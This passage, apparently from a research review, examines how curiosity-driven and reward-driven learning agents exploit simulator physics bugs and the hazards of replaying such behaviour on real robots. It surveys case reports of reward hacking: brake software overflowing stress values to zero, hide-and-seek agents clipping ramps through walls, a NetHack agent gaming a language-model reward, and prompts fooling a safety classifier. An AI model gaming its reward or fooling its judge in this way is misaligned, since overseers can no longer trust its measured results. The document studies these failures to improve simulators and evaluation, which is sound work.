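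Physics engines are mostly deterministic, but contact errors can be so sensitive to small differences that they look random to the agent. With full correction at 240 steps a second, each extra millimetre of overlap makes the cube leave 0.24 m/s faster. If the agent can only measure the cube's height to within 5 mm, its prediction can be wrong by 1.2 m/s, or 24 times the model's original spread. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys don't move randomly, but their motion is so hard to predict that a curious robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else.

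### The noisy television

Researchers call this weakness the noisy-television problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching static on a television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. A launch bug is like the second television, because the cube jumps only when the arm presses it.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is to predict only what is relevant to the agent's own actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails once the agent can control the noisy TV with a remote. The remedy would also fail to exclude the cube's speed, because that speed depends on the arm's actions.

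Burda and colleagues built the television into a simulated maze for their large-scale study. The maze had nine rooms and a reward only at the goal. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, while an agent with no curiosity never found it. Adding the television and an action that changed its channel at random drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

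In the same study, curious agents reached a software error by accident. Two of them played the video game Pong against each other, and their rallies grew so long that the program running the game began to cycle randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents. They presumably reached the error because long rallies were interesting in themselves, since no agent could have learned to expect the colours before seeing them.

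Novelty based on stored examples has the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe how Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for screens unlike any it had stored. The agent soon left the first room, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Each new combination of these counted as a new screen. Whidden then required a larger difference for a reward, and the agent went on to explore the map.

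Raising the threshold worked because the flowers changed only a small part of the screen. It would not stop the launches, because a threshold high enough to exclude a cube 1.5 m from any stored result would also exclude every ordinary push.

Other remedies change what the agent has to predict. In Burda and colleagues' random network distillation, one network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and the agent's reward is the remaining error. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so randomness in what happens next does not make that output harder to predict. On the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent scored an average of 8,152, while one that predicted the next observation scored 400. The second agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because the game randomly repeated some of its actions, so it could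 never reliably predict which room it would be in. Random network distillation would reward the first views of the cube in mid-air or on the floor, and the reward would fade as such views became common.

*Curiosity-Critic* trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain after learning, and rewards only the excess:

reward = current error − estimated final error.

For the cube that jumps half the time, both terms settle at 2.35 m/s and the reward goes to zero. If the launches are predictable in principle but too complex for this network to learn, the estimate includes that error too, so the reward still fades. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid world with both learnable and random squares, where it produced a more accurate model than plain prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation did.

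Noise can still raise disagreement between models. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) turned the first state of a chain into a trap that randomly held the agent or let it go. Models trained on different samples disagreed about the trap, which slowed exploration, but the agent still explored the chain.

None of these remedies removes the attraction of a new bug that behaves consistently. The agent can learn such a bug, so methods that reward learnable surprises will reward it until the agent has learned it.

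### How a task reward treats the same bug

An agent that maximizes a task reward uses a simulator error only if the error increases that reward. If the reward is higher the closer the cube stops to a mark on the table, a launch that leaves the cube 1.5 m away gets a low reward, and training makes such launches less likely. Zhou and colleagues' flying can was an error of this kind. If the reward is instead the distance the cube travels, a launch gets a higher reward than any push. The agent will then launch the cube at every opportunity, and the reward will not fade with repetition.

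OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited simulator errors that increased their reward. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders learned to force ramps through the wall by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle, so that seekers couldn't use them to climb over walls. A novelty-seeking agent might have made the same discovery with any object, useful or not, and then moved on. A novelty search would therefore probably find more kinds of error, while a task reward would probably lead agents to repeat the few that increase it.

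Many systems add the curiosity reward to the task reward. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight of 0.01 when they combined it with sparse game scores. That weight would reduce the cube's raw surprise of 4,418 to about 44, still far more than a task reward of 1. They also rescaled the rewards, which makes such an extreme ratio less likely, but a small weight alone does not ensure that the task reward outweighs the curiosity reward.

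### Replaying the motion on a robot

The simplest prediction for hardware concerns replay, in which a researcher sends a physical arm the same commands that produced a motion in the simulator. The arm receives those commands without the simulator bug that affected the original motion.

Robot arms often follow a target position with a controller that acts like a spring, pulling harder the further the arm is from its target. Suppose the exploit needs a target 2 cm below the surface of the table. The real fingertip stops at the surface, and with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m it presses down with

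F = 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 N,

about the weight of a 10 kg object. At 500 N/m it would press with only 10 N. The same command can therefore be harmless on a compliant arm and damaging on a stiff one.

How quickly the force rises also matters. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) defines impact as the increase in sensed force from one time step to the next, or zero if the force falls. The robot hand in that paper received 20 commands a second. At that rate, a target that sinks steadily through the 2 cm over one second produces twenty impacts of 5 N each. If the target drops the full distance in a single step and the arm follows quickly, the impact can approach 100 N. A search that ignores force won't favor the slow descent for its smaller impacts.

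Some spectacular exploits involve no forceful command. A cube that starts an episode inside the table launches even if the arm never moves, but if the episode were replayed on the real robot, neither the arm nor the cube would move. A motion that looks dull in simulation, however, may hold a fingertip deep inside a soft simulated table for several seconds. The number of launches in an archive is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its motions are. A researcher would learn more by checking how far the commanded positions lie inside solid objects and how fast the joints have to move.

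### Running the same search on a robot

Researchers can also run the same search on the physical robot, where the agent learns from what happens there, using the objective instead of the stored motions. It can no longer find launches that create energy, so what it learns depends on which other behaviors score well.

When the descriptor is the cube's final position, novelty search again leads first to the floor, where a cube can easily score tens of times as much as on the table. A gentle push is enough to knock the cube off the table, although someone then has to pick it up.

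Later throws need more force to land somewhere new. A cube takes 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 75 cm high. If it leaves the edge at 0.1 m/s, it lands 4 cm out. To land 1.5 m out, it must leave at 3.8 m/s. Bounces and slides change the exact distances, but as landing spots cover the floor near the table, the highest scores go to harder slaps. The objective would therefore favour more force even though it has no term for force.

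Rewarding surprise can favour forceful contact more directly. When Huang and colleagues rewarded a simulated hand only for surprise, it produced impacts of 5 to 15 N. They also wanted to reward the hand for surprises about the penalty it received for hard contact. They decided against simply adding this reward because the agent would have accepted very hard impacts whenever it predicted the penalty poorly. Instead, they reduced the curiosity reward as the penalty grew.

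Games are a looser comparison. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the random-network agent's reward spiked when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. After collecting all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states may stay interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. On a robot, a fall or a hard collision would be similarly rare.

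### Breakage and future novelty

One reason to doubt the relearning prediction is that a curious agent that plans ahead should protect itself, because it can't discover anything more once the robot is broken. This objection doesn't apply to replay, because replaying a stored motion involves no planning.

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death became "just another transition" to the agent. The curious agents still avoided dying, because it sent them back to the start, which they had already seen many times and could predict. In Breakout, they learned to keep the ball in play because the pattern of bricks became more complicated as the game went on.

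However, these agents were avoiding situations with little novelty, and a robot's breakage might be novel. Suppose ordinary pushes earn 0.5 per step and the agent values each step at 0.99 times the one before, the discount Burda and colleagues used for curiosity in the random-network experiments. All future pushes together are then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. A single event with a surprise of 4,418 is worth far more, even if the robot never moves again. If the program caps surprise at 12.5, staying intact and continuing to push is worth more than breaking.

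Under the surprise formula, the choice of units can determine whether an agent benefits from surviving. With speeds in metres per second, the formula's second term is −2.1, and the total reward for an ordinary push is −1.6. An agent whose rewards stop when it breaks would therefore benefit from breaking as soon as possible. With speeds in centimetres per second, the reward for the same push is about 3, and the incentive reverses. Burda and colleagues note in the large-scale study that negative rewards make an agent end its episode quickly. The squared error avoids this problem because it is never negative.

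The agent would also have to predict that breakage is permanent. It cannot learn this from its own experience, because permanent breakage would end that experience. In a laboratory, breakage usually isn't permanent anyway, because someone repairs the robot and restarts the program. The repair may take the researchers a week, but the learning algorithm does not register the delay, so the only effect of a broken finger on the algorithm is a restart.

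Theory supports both sides. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that an idealized information-seeking agent does not mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could not escape. A broken robot is such a trap. In a demonstration from *AIXIjs* (2017), the same type of agent ignored a source of noise next to its starting position, while two randomness-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch the noise.

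Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in any computable environment. They prove that, unless near-maximal reward is available forever, such an agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1, because it has to keep trying everything. An incapacitated agent has lost any recognizable opportunity to bring about its own destruction.

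Orseau and colleagues' agent values information and loses all future information in a trap, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agents must keep testing whether some untried action leads to a better reward. Real curiosity methods come with neither guarantee, and the theorem does not predict when the destruction would happen. Its most useful lesson for robotics is that hardware can violate an assumption behind much of reinforcement learning, that an agent can get from any state back to any other and so recover from every mistake. This holds in a simulator with a reset button but not for a robot with a snapped tendon. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, which in robotics could be a human operator who knows what will break the arm.

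### Limited motors and scarce trials

Physical motors can produce only limited force, which restricts both replay and relearning. A controller that caps the fingertip's force at 30 N would reduce the 100 N press to 30 N. However, Huang and colleagues point out that researchers cannot set the cap very low. Hammering a nail or turning a lever briefly requires high force, so the cap has to allow it, and the robot can then use that force at any point in its motion.

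Limiting motor force also does not limit the force of a collision. The moving part of an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg and a speed of 1 m/s carries 1 joule of kinetic energy. A hard surface that stops it within 1 mm exerts an average force of 1,000 N, even if the motors exert almost no force at that moment. When a legged robot falls, gravity supplies the energy. A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops half a metre releases about 147 joules, and weaker motors may only make a fall more likely. *SafeExplorer* (2026) treats falls as a source of hardware damage. Its method reduced falls while a legged robot learned, but only in simulation.

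Software can impose stricter limits than the motors do. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) ran a curious agent on a real iCub humanoid. The agent chose where to explore, while a separate low-level controller kept the robot within set constraints. With such a controller, the constraints affect what the agent can discover at least as much as its curiosity does.

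The shortage of real trials is a stronger objection to relearning. The random-network agents typically trained on 1.97 billion frames of a game, enough for an accident that happens once in a million frames to occur about 2,000 times. Huang and colleagues trained their simulated hand for 500,000 steps but the real one for only 25,000, or about 21 minutes at 20 steps a second. At the same rate per step, the accident would have a 2.5% chance of happening even once on the real hand.

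But many hazards are common. An arm that pushes objects at random will soon push one off the table, and an untrained legged robot falls almost immediately. Better methods also need fewer trials. With Pathak and colleagues' disagreement method, a real Sawyer arm learned to interact with objects from fewer than 1,000 examples. The trained arm touched unfamiliar objects on about 67% of attempts, against 17% for random actions. It could choose where to reach, at what angle, and whether to push or grasp, but not how hard to hit, so it could not discover harder blows. The shortage of trials doesn't matter for replay, since a single run can press a fingertip into a table.

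### Physical loopholes

Real physics has no bugs, so relearning on hardware can't produce the most extreme results. But the search can still use physical effects that its designers overlooked.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolution to design a real electronic circuit. They wanted an oscillator that produced a steady signal, and they deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set its timing. Evolution instead produced a radio, which scored nearly perfectly by using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The experiment shows that a search can find unintended solutions in the real world without any software error. However, the search followed a task score, not novelty, so it is not evidence that novelty-seeking robots do the same.

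Measurements on a physical robot can also be wrong. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the cube and the tracking software mistakes an object 1.5 m away for the cube, the archive records the same 75-fold novelty as it did for the launch. A search would then learn to hide the cube behind the gripper, which puts no strain on the hardware.

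## Case reports of exploits found by diversity search and by reward

In the published cases, nearly all the clear physics exploits come from searches that rewarded performance on a task, even though simulator errors can earn very high novelty scores. The diversity searches produced odd or rough behaviour that a real robot might repeat. Most of the cases appear in two collections of researchers' own stories. Lehman and colleagues gathered the first from artificial evolution, and its 2026 successor, by Dharna and colleagues, covers machine learning more widely.

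### Forcing open a disabled gripper

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found ways to push the box, grasp it and throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. They expected only clumsy pushes, but the search found a way to force the gripper open by hitting the box with it. The arm pushed the box towards its base, drew the gripper in closer and swept the gripper quickly across the table. The box forced the fingers apart and lodged between them, which let the arm carry it to many positions.

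The same trick filled many cells of the archive, one for each new position. The researchers had assumed that a gripper that could not open itself would stay shut. The trick can work without an error in the physics. For example, if a spring or motor held the fingers closed, the same force would press them against the box once it was between them. On a real gripper, the result would depend on the gears. Some gears turn when an outside force moves the fingers, while others lock and could break under a blow hard enough to open the fingers.

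Lehman and colleagues do not specify whether the arm was physical. If it was, a diversity search learned to strike an object on real hardware. Simulation seems more likely, because MAP-Elites needs many trials. Maestre, Cully and colleagues (2015) also tested a related search on a simulated two-armed PR2 robot in *Bootstrapping interactions with objects from raw sensorimotor data*.

Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *From exploration to control*, used a diversity search in simulation to collect ways of throwing a ball into a basket, then tried them on a real Baxter robot. The arm supplied the energy for these throws, so an archive full of flying objects is not by itself evidence of a simulator error.

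### Moving without feet

Cully and colleagues built a map of gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. Each leg's share could take five values from 0% to 100%, giving 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them, keeping the fastest gait it found for each. Lehman and colleagues report that it even filled the cell in which no foot ever touches the ground, which Cully's team had thought impossible. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

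The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial to measure the steady gait rather than the starting position, so any foot contact before the flip did not count. The solution was otherwise legitimate, since the descriptor recorded foot contact and the robot was using its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class it as unexpected but valid, so there was no bug to fix. A real robot could probably do the same, but it would have to throw itself onto its back, and anything mounted there would take the impact.

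A simulated humanoid later found a similar solution. The standard walking task ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff to see what their quality-diversity method would find without it. The descriptor was again the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground.

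Restoring the cutoff would rule this out. Dharna and colleagues describe the case as an exploit of bugs in a physics engine, but they identify no bug, only the missing cutoff. A person can also slide along on their hips. A real humanoid would still fall at the start of every attempt, but it might not slide as fast, because its speed would depend on the friction between its casing and the floor, which simulators often get wrong.

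Both experiments used foot contact as the descriptor, and both methods are designed to fill as many cells as possible, so any such search will look for a way to move without feet. Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance between the two robots as support for their view that such creativity is "the rule and not the exception", but it is better evidence for the influence of the descriptor.

### Free energy, overflow and walking up walls

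Some of Karl Sims's simulated creatures scored well by toppling over, and some exploited two errors in his simulator. When he selected them for swimming, some twitched small body parts very quickly. Lehman and colleagues explain that his program updated motion with a simple Euler method, whose errors on fast movements accumulated and propelled the creatures. When he selected them for jumping, some knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims patched the errors, and the creatures then evolved many physically valid ways of moving. A real robot that copied the jumpers would not leave the ground, because the bug that launched them existed only in the simulator.

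Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, because their calculated stability was higher. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground and the engine's correction pushed them up again, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step.

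In this case the search could change the simulation's accuracy by changing the robot's body. A diversity search with body size as a descriptor would also have tried these tiny robots, however badly they moved, whereas selection for locomotion made more and more of them.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on them. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, and did not include novelty. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They used forces so large that the numbers no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the program recorded zero stress. The same commands would apply an enormous force to a real aircraft.

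In the video game *NERO*, players train simulated robots and can put up walls to teach them to avoid obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

### Reward-driven behaviour that real physics allows

Task rewards also lead to strange behaviour without any simulator error. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and scored them on the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Lehman and colleagues report that most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high as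 before. They were long poles with a few heavy blocks on top, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. The simulator handled the fall correctly, so a real robot built this way would fall the same way.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, that had to reach a point in mid-air. A change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer use it to turn towards distant targets, and evolution took five times as long as before. The arm instead turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round a little, and repeated this until it reached the target. A real arm could do the same if friction in the unpowered joint held it still during the slow turn but not during the whip. As with Ecarlat's gripper, disabling a part led to a violent workaround,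 but here the search rewarded success at a task.

The reward can also depend on what a person sees. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people compared short videos of a simulated claw and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A real claw could create the same illusion without touching anything.

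The clearest case of strain on real hardware in either collection also came from a task reward. Degrave and colleagues trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak in Switzerland, a fusion reactor that uses magnets to hold a hot gas called plasma in place. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, the network kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it. The engineers had always known not to use the coils this way, but nobody had included that in the reward.

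### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers, in MuJoCo. The hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the reverse. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

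In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edges. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away from the seekers indefinitely, using it as a screen. A fast enough robot on an endless plain could do the same. The researchers enclosed the play area and gave a reward of −10 to agents that went too far outside an 18 m square.

The hiders then learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator moved the agents' bodies directly, even when they were off the ground. Bowen Baker told Inverse that this "box surfing"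 was probably what surprised the team most.

Box surfing is a borderline physics exploit. MuJoCo correctly computed the effect of the force the designers had allowed, and Quanta Magazine points out that nothing in the program forbade climbing on boxes. But no real robot could propel itself this way, so the behaviour depends on unrealistic physics. The researchers left it in, and the hiders eventually learned to defend against it by locking every box before building a shelter.

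The hiders' trick of forcing ramps through the outer wall is a clearer case, because it relied on clipping, which no real wall would allow. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics and leave preventing such behaviour to future research.

### Curious agents in the same environment

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this environment without the game, rewarding them for exploration instead. Of these reports, this comes closest to a direct comparison between a task reward and a novelty reward. Their main method, count-based exploration, counts an agent's visits to each state and rewards it for reaching rarely visited ones. They tried three definitions of a state: the boxes' positions alone; the boxes' positions, rotations and velocities; and everything that one to three agents could observe. They also tested random network distillation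 on the full observations. All the objects and agents started in one quarter of the area to leave plenty of space to explore.

The boxes and agents moved furthest when the tally recorded only the boxes' positions. When it recorded more information, the agents moved less and the boxes much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting based on the full observations. In its account of the project, OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion".

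The drop probably happens because a richer definition of novelty gives the agent easier ways to be novel. It can reach a rare state by turning a box slightly or, under the fullest definition, by moving itself. An agent with a very broad measure of novelty might therefore touch objects less than one that seeks only new object positions. It would then have fewer opportunities to exploit contact errors, and on a real robot it might also have fewer collisions that could damage the hardware.

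Baker and colleagues report no physics exploits by the exploring agents. The version that counted box positions could in principle have rewarded an exploit, because a box forced through a wall would be somewhere no box had been before. The published comparison measured how far things moved and did not count exploits. The researchers also stopped training these agents when their movement levelled off, whereas box surfing took hundreds of millions of games to appear. These results therefore don't show that curiosity leads to fewer exploits than competition.

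### False novelty outside physics engines

Neither collection includes a curiosity-driven agent that exploited a physics engine. The nearest case is Whidden's *Pokémon* agent, which got stuck looking at animated flowers, but the game was working correctly. Dharna and colleagues describe three more recent systems in which a search for diversity or apparent progress ran into an error. These systems involve programs, text and a computer game, but the errors have counterparts in robotics.

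ACES, a 2024 system by Pourcel and colleagues, fills a MAP-Elites archive with programming puzzles. One language model writes each puzzle, and another labels the skills needed to solve it. These labels serve as the behaviour descriptor. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writing model started to add comments that listed skills the code did not require, and the labelling model copied those skills into its labels. Most of the archive filled with simple scripts unrelated to their labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. A faulty object tracker on a robot could similarly fill an archive with mislabelled behaviours.

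Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Samvelyan and colleagues scored each prompt's performance by a classifier's estimate of how likely the answer was to be unsafe. The archive filled with prompts whose safe answers the classifier misclassified as unsafe. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them was harder to exploit. The fault was in the performance score, not the descriptor, as it is when a launch bug makes a simulated push look efficient.

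Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent in the dungeon game *NetHack* an extra reward for whatever a language model rated as progress. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, but without leaving the first level, by eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster then kept changing its appearance at random, and the task counted as complete when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had missed this loophole. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because it explored more of the game's rare mechanics. If so, exploration led the agent to the error and the task reward reinforced the behaviour. A robot trained with curiosity and task rewards could come to rely on an error in the simulator's contact physics in the same way.

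### Testing the pattern

The table sorts the sixteen cases above that involve simulated bodies or machines. It leaves out the tokamak, which was real, and the deliberate throws.

| What drove the search | Depends on wrong physics | Possible in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | None | Forced gripper, elbow walking, hip sliding |
| Task reward | Twitching swimmers, self-launching jumpers, vibrating soft robots, wall walking, overflowing brakes, box surfing, ramps through walls | Toppling creatures, static towers, pole-vaulters, whipping arm, claw in front of the camera, hiders running off with a wall |

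The pattern holds, but only three of the sixteen cases come from diversity search. Any three of the sixteen picked at random would all be possible in reality 15% of the time, or 21% if box surfing counts as possible. These figures are only a rough guide because the cases are not a random sample, but even in a random sample the pattern would be weak evidence.

The measures also differ in whether they have limits. A foot's share of time on the ground must fall between 0% and 100%, and Ecarlat's descriptor covered only positions on the tabletop, so a robot that flew to the ceiling would gain little under either measure. A swimmer's speed has no such limit, so a reward for speed keeps rising as the simulation error grows. The contrast in the table might therefore reflect the difference between bounded and unbounded measures. A diversity search that recorded where an object came to rest anywhere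 in the room would be a fairer comparison with Sims's swimmers.

All three diversity cases also come from quality-diversity methods, which select for performance within each cell. For the six-legged robot, performance meant speed. So these cases don't show what a search for novelty alone would do with a faulty contact model.

Researchers also notice exploits differently in the two kinds of search. Someone who rewards a task usually looks at the best result, where a physics exploit tends to stand out. Krcah saw a nearly tenfold improvement, and Feldt saw a hard problem solved almost immediately. A diversity search returns thousands of results, and watching all 13,000 gaits in the six-legged robot's map for five seconds each would take about 18 hours. Researchers noticed the elbow gait because its cell should have been empty. A gait that gained a little speed from a contact error would have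 landed in an ordinary cell and looked like a good gait. Diversity searches could contain many small physics exploits that nobody has looked for.

The three diversity cases were also all rough, involving a blow, a flip and a fall. This fits the idea that such searches lead to rough behaviour, but reporting bias again makes it weak evidence, because people don't submit stories about robots that found a new and gentle way to walk. Several of the reward-driven cases were just as rough, including the falling pole-vaulters and the whipping arm.

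### What the two collections can and cannot show

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to artificial evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories from more than 100 researchers. Of these stories, 16 are new and 10 come from the public record. Their call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave hacking a reward function as an example. They also approached researchers they thought had a suitable story.

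A call worded like this will attract more stories about rewards than about novelty. Reward-driven search was also more common. Lehman and colleagues describe selection for a chosen goal as the most common kind of selection in engineering applications. So even if both kinds of search ran into errors equally often, most of the stories would be about rewards.

The collections are strong evidence that particular exploits can happen. One well-documented soft robot is enough to show that a search can shrink a body to get a longer time step. The reports come largely from the people who did the work, and many explain the cause and the fix, which helps anyone building a simulator. The causes are also varied, so a designer who has fixed the integrator may still have a collision bug, a numerical overflow or a missing boundary.

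These case reports cannot show how often such exploits occur, because they do not record how many searches ran without one. Lehman and colleagues claim that their stories highlight "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice", but they also propose a survey of researchers to measure this. Surprise depends on what the researcher expected, so a team that had foreseen elbow walking would have had no surprising result to report.

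The true rate could be higher or lower than the collections suggest. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Exploits that were easy to fix, or too dull to retell, would then go unreported. Estimating the rate would require running a diversity search and a task reward in the same simulator and automatically checking every trial for impossible speeds and deep overlaps. Zhou and colleagues' audit of robot benchmarks, which counted flying cans and similar errors episode by episode, suggests that such checks are practical.

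## Replaying behaviours found in simulation on real robots

Researchers can run behaviours from a diversity search on a physical robot to find out how many depend on simulator errors. *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets* (Huber, Hélénon and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of 7,183 grasping motions that had all succeeded in simulation. Only 34% succeeded on the real robots. The other 66% were not necessarily dangerous, and many may not have exploited the simulator.

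### Testing 7,183 grasps

Huber and colleagues found the motions by searching in PyBullet with three quality-diversity methods. Each search simulated 400,000 attempts to reach for and grasp an object. NSMBS and DC-NSMBS build on novelty search and record only whether a grasp succeeded. ME-scs, a variant of MAP-Elites, also favours grasps that use little energy and hold the object firmly.

The researchers replayed the successful grasps on a Baxter robot and a Franka Research 3 arm, both with two-finger grippers, and on a UR5 arm with a dexterous Schunk hand. The 32 objects came from a standard test set and included a plum, a padlock and a power drill. Before each attempt, a person placed the object as close as possible to its simulated position. The arm then repeated the simulated motion without feedback, so it could not adjust if the object was a few millimetres out of place. A grasp counted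 as a success if the gripper kept hold of the object when the researchers disturbed it.

| Grouped by | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| Search method | NSMBS 31%, DC-NSMBS 33%, ME-scs 41% |
| Robot | Baxter 33%, UR5 38%, Franka 44% |
| Object size | Small 38%, medium 44%, large 29% |

The overall 34% mostly reflects the Baxter's results, since it made 6,815 of the attempts, while the UR5 made 191 and the Franka 177. With only 177 attempts, the Franka's 44% could be off by about 7 percentage points in either direction by chance. Huber and colleagues also caution that the Baxter's figure is too low for a fair comparison, because its longer experiment left time to try more of the difficult objects.

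ME-scs did 8 to 10 points better than the two methods that ignored the quality of a successful grasp. This makes sense because a grasp that holds an object firmly in simulation has some margin for error in reality. But the published figures do not separate the effect of the method from that of the robot or the object, so either of these may explain part of the difference.

The experiment also had no comparison group of grasps found with an ordinary task reward, so it cannot show whether the search for variety lowered the transfer ratio. It did not test the most dramatic simulator errors either. If the engine had launched an object out of the gripper, the grasp would have failed in simulation and the researchers would not have replayed it. Only exploits that helped a gripper hold an object could be replayed on the real robots.

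### Why most of the grasps failed

Huber and colleagues identify five common causes of failure. The last column of the table is an inference about how each would usually affect a robot.

| Cause | In simulation | Likely result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | One set of friction values covers the whole object, although its surfaces differ | The object slips out of the fingers |
| Contact | The gripper enters part of the object and lifts it | The fingers hit the surface, then press on the object or knock it away |
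| Mass distribution | Pushing on one side lifts the object, and the gripper catches it in the air | The object slides or tips over |
| Shape | The gripper holds a part that exists only in the computer model | The fingers close on nothing |
| Fragile grasp | The grasp works only if every position is almost exact | The object shifts and escapes |

The gripper inside the object is a clear physics exploit, a case of clipping. The object that rises when pushed on one side is another, because the simulator modelled the object's weight distribution only roughly. The other causes are harder to call exploits. The computer model of the padlock, for example, was so coarse that it included parts the real padlock did not have, but the engine may have computed contact with those parts correctly. A fragile grasp may be physically possible and fail only because nobody can place a real object exactly where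 the simulated one was.

Huber and colleagues do not report how many failures had each cause, so the share of grasps that relied on a physics exploit is at most 66% and may be far lower. They also mention causes unrelated to the search, such as inaccurate motor models and a cable on the Schunk hand that blocked some motions.

They also see a use for the exploits. An engineer could use a diversity search to look for weaknesses in a simulator, pick out the suspicious grasps and fix whatever made them work.

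### Domain randomization as a filter

Domain randomization varies the simulator's physical parameters at random so that only behaviours robust to the changes survive. The idea goes back at least to 1997, when Nick Jakobi proposed hiding badly simulated effects in an "envelope of noise" (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, *Crossing the Reality Gap*, 2013). Researchers usually randomize the simulator while a policy is learning, but Huber and colleagues first used randomization to filter grasps they had already found.

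They simulated each grasp 100 more times with random changes and gave it the score

f = number of successes / 100.

One version of the test varied the object's starting position with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the measured error of the vision system. A second added noise to the joints, and a third raised the rolling and spinning friction to as much as four times its normal value. A fourth combined all three changes.

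Suppose a grasp works only if a cube is within 2 mm of its expected position along one direction. If the cube's position varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the grasp will succeed in about 31 of the 100 repeats. A grasp that works within 10 mm will succeed in about 95. The second grasp scores higher on the filter and should also do better on a real table.

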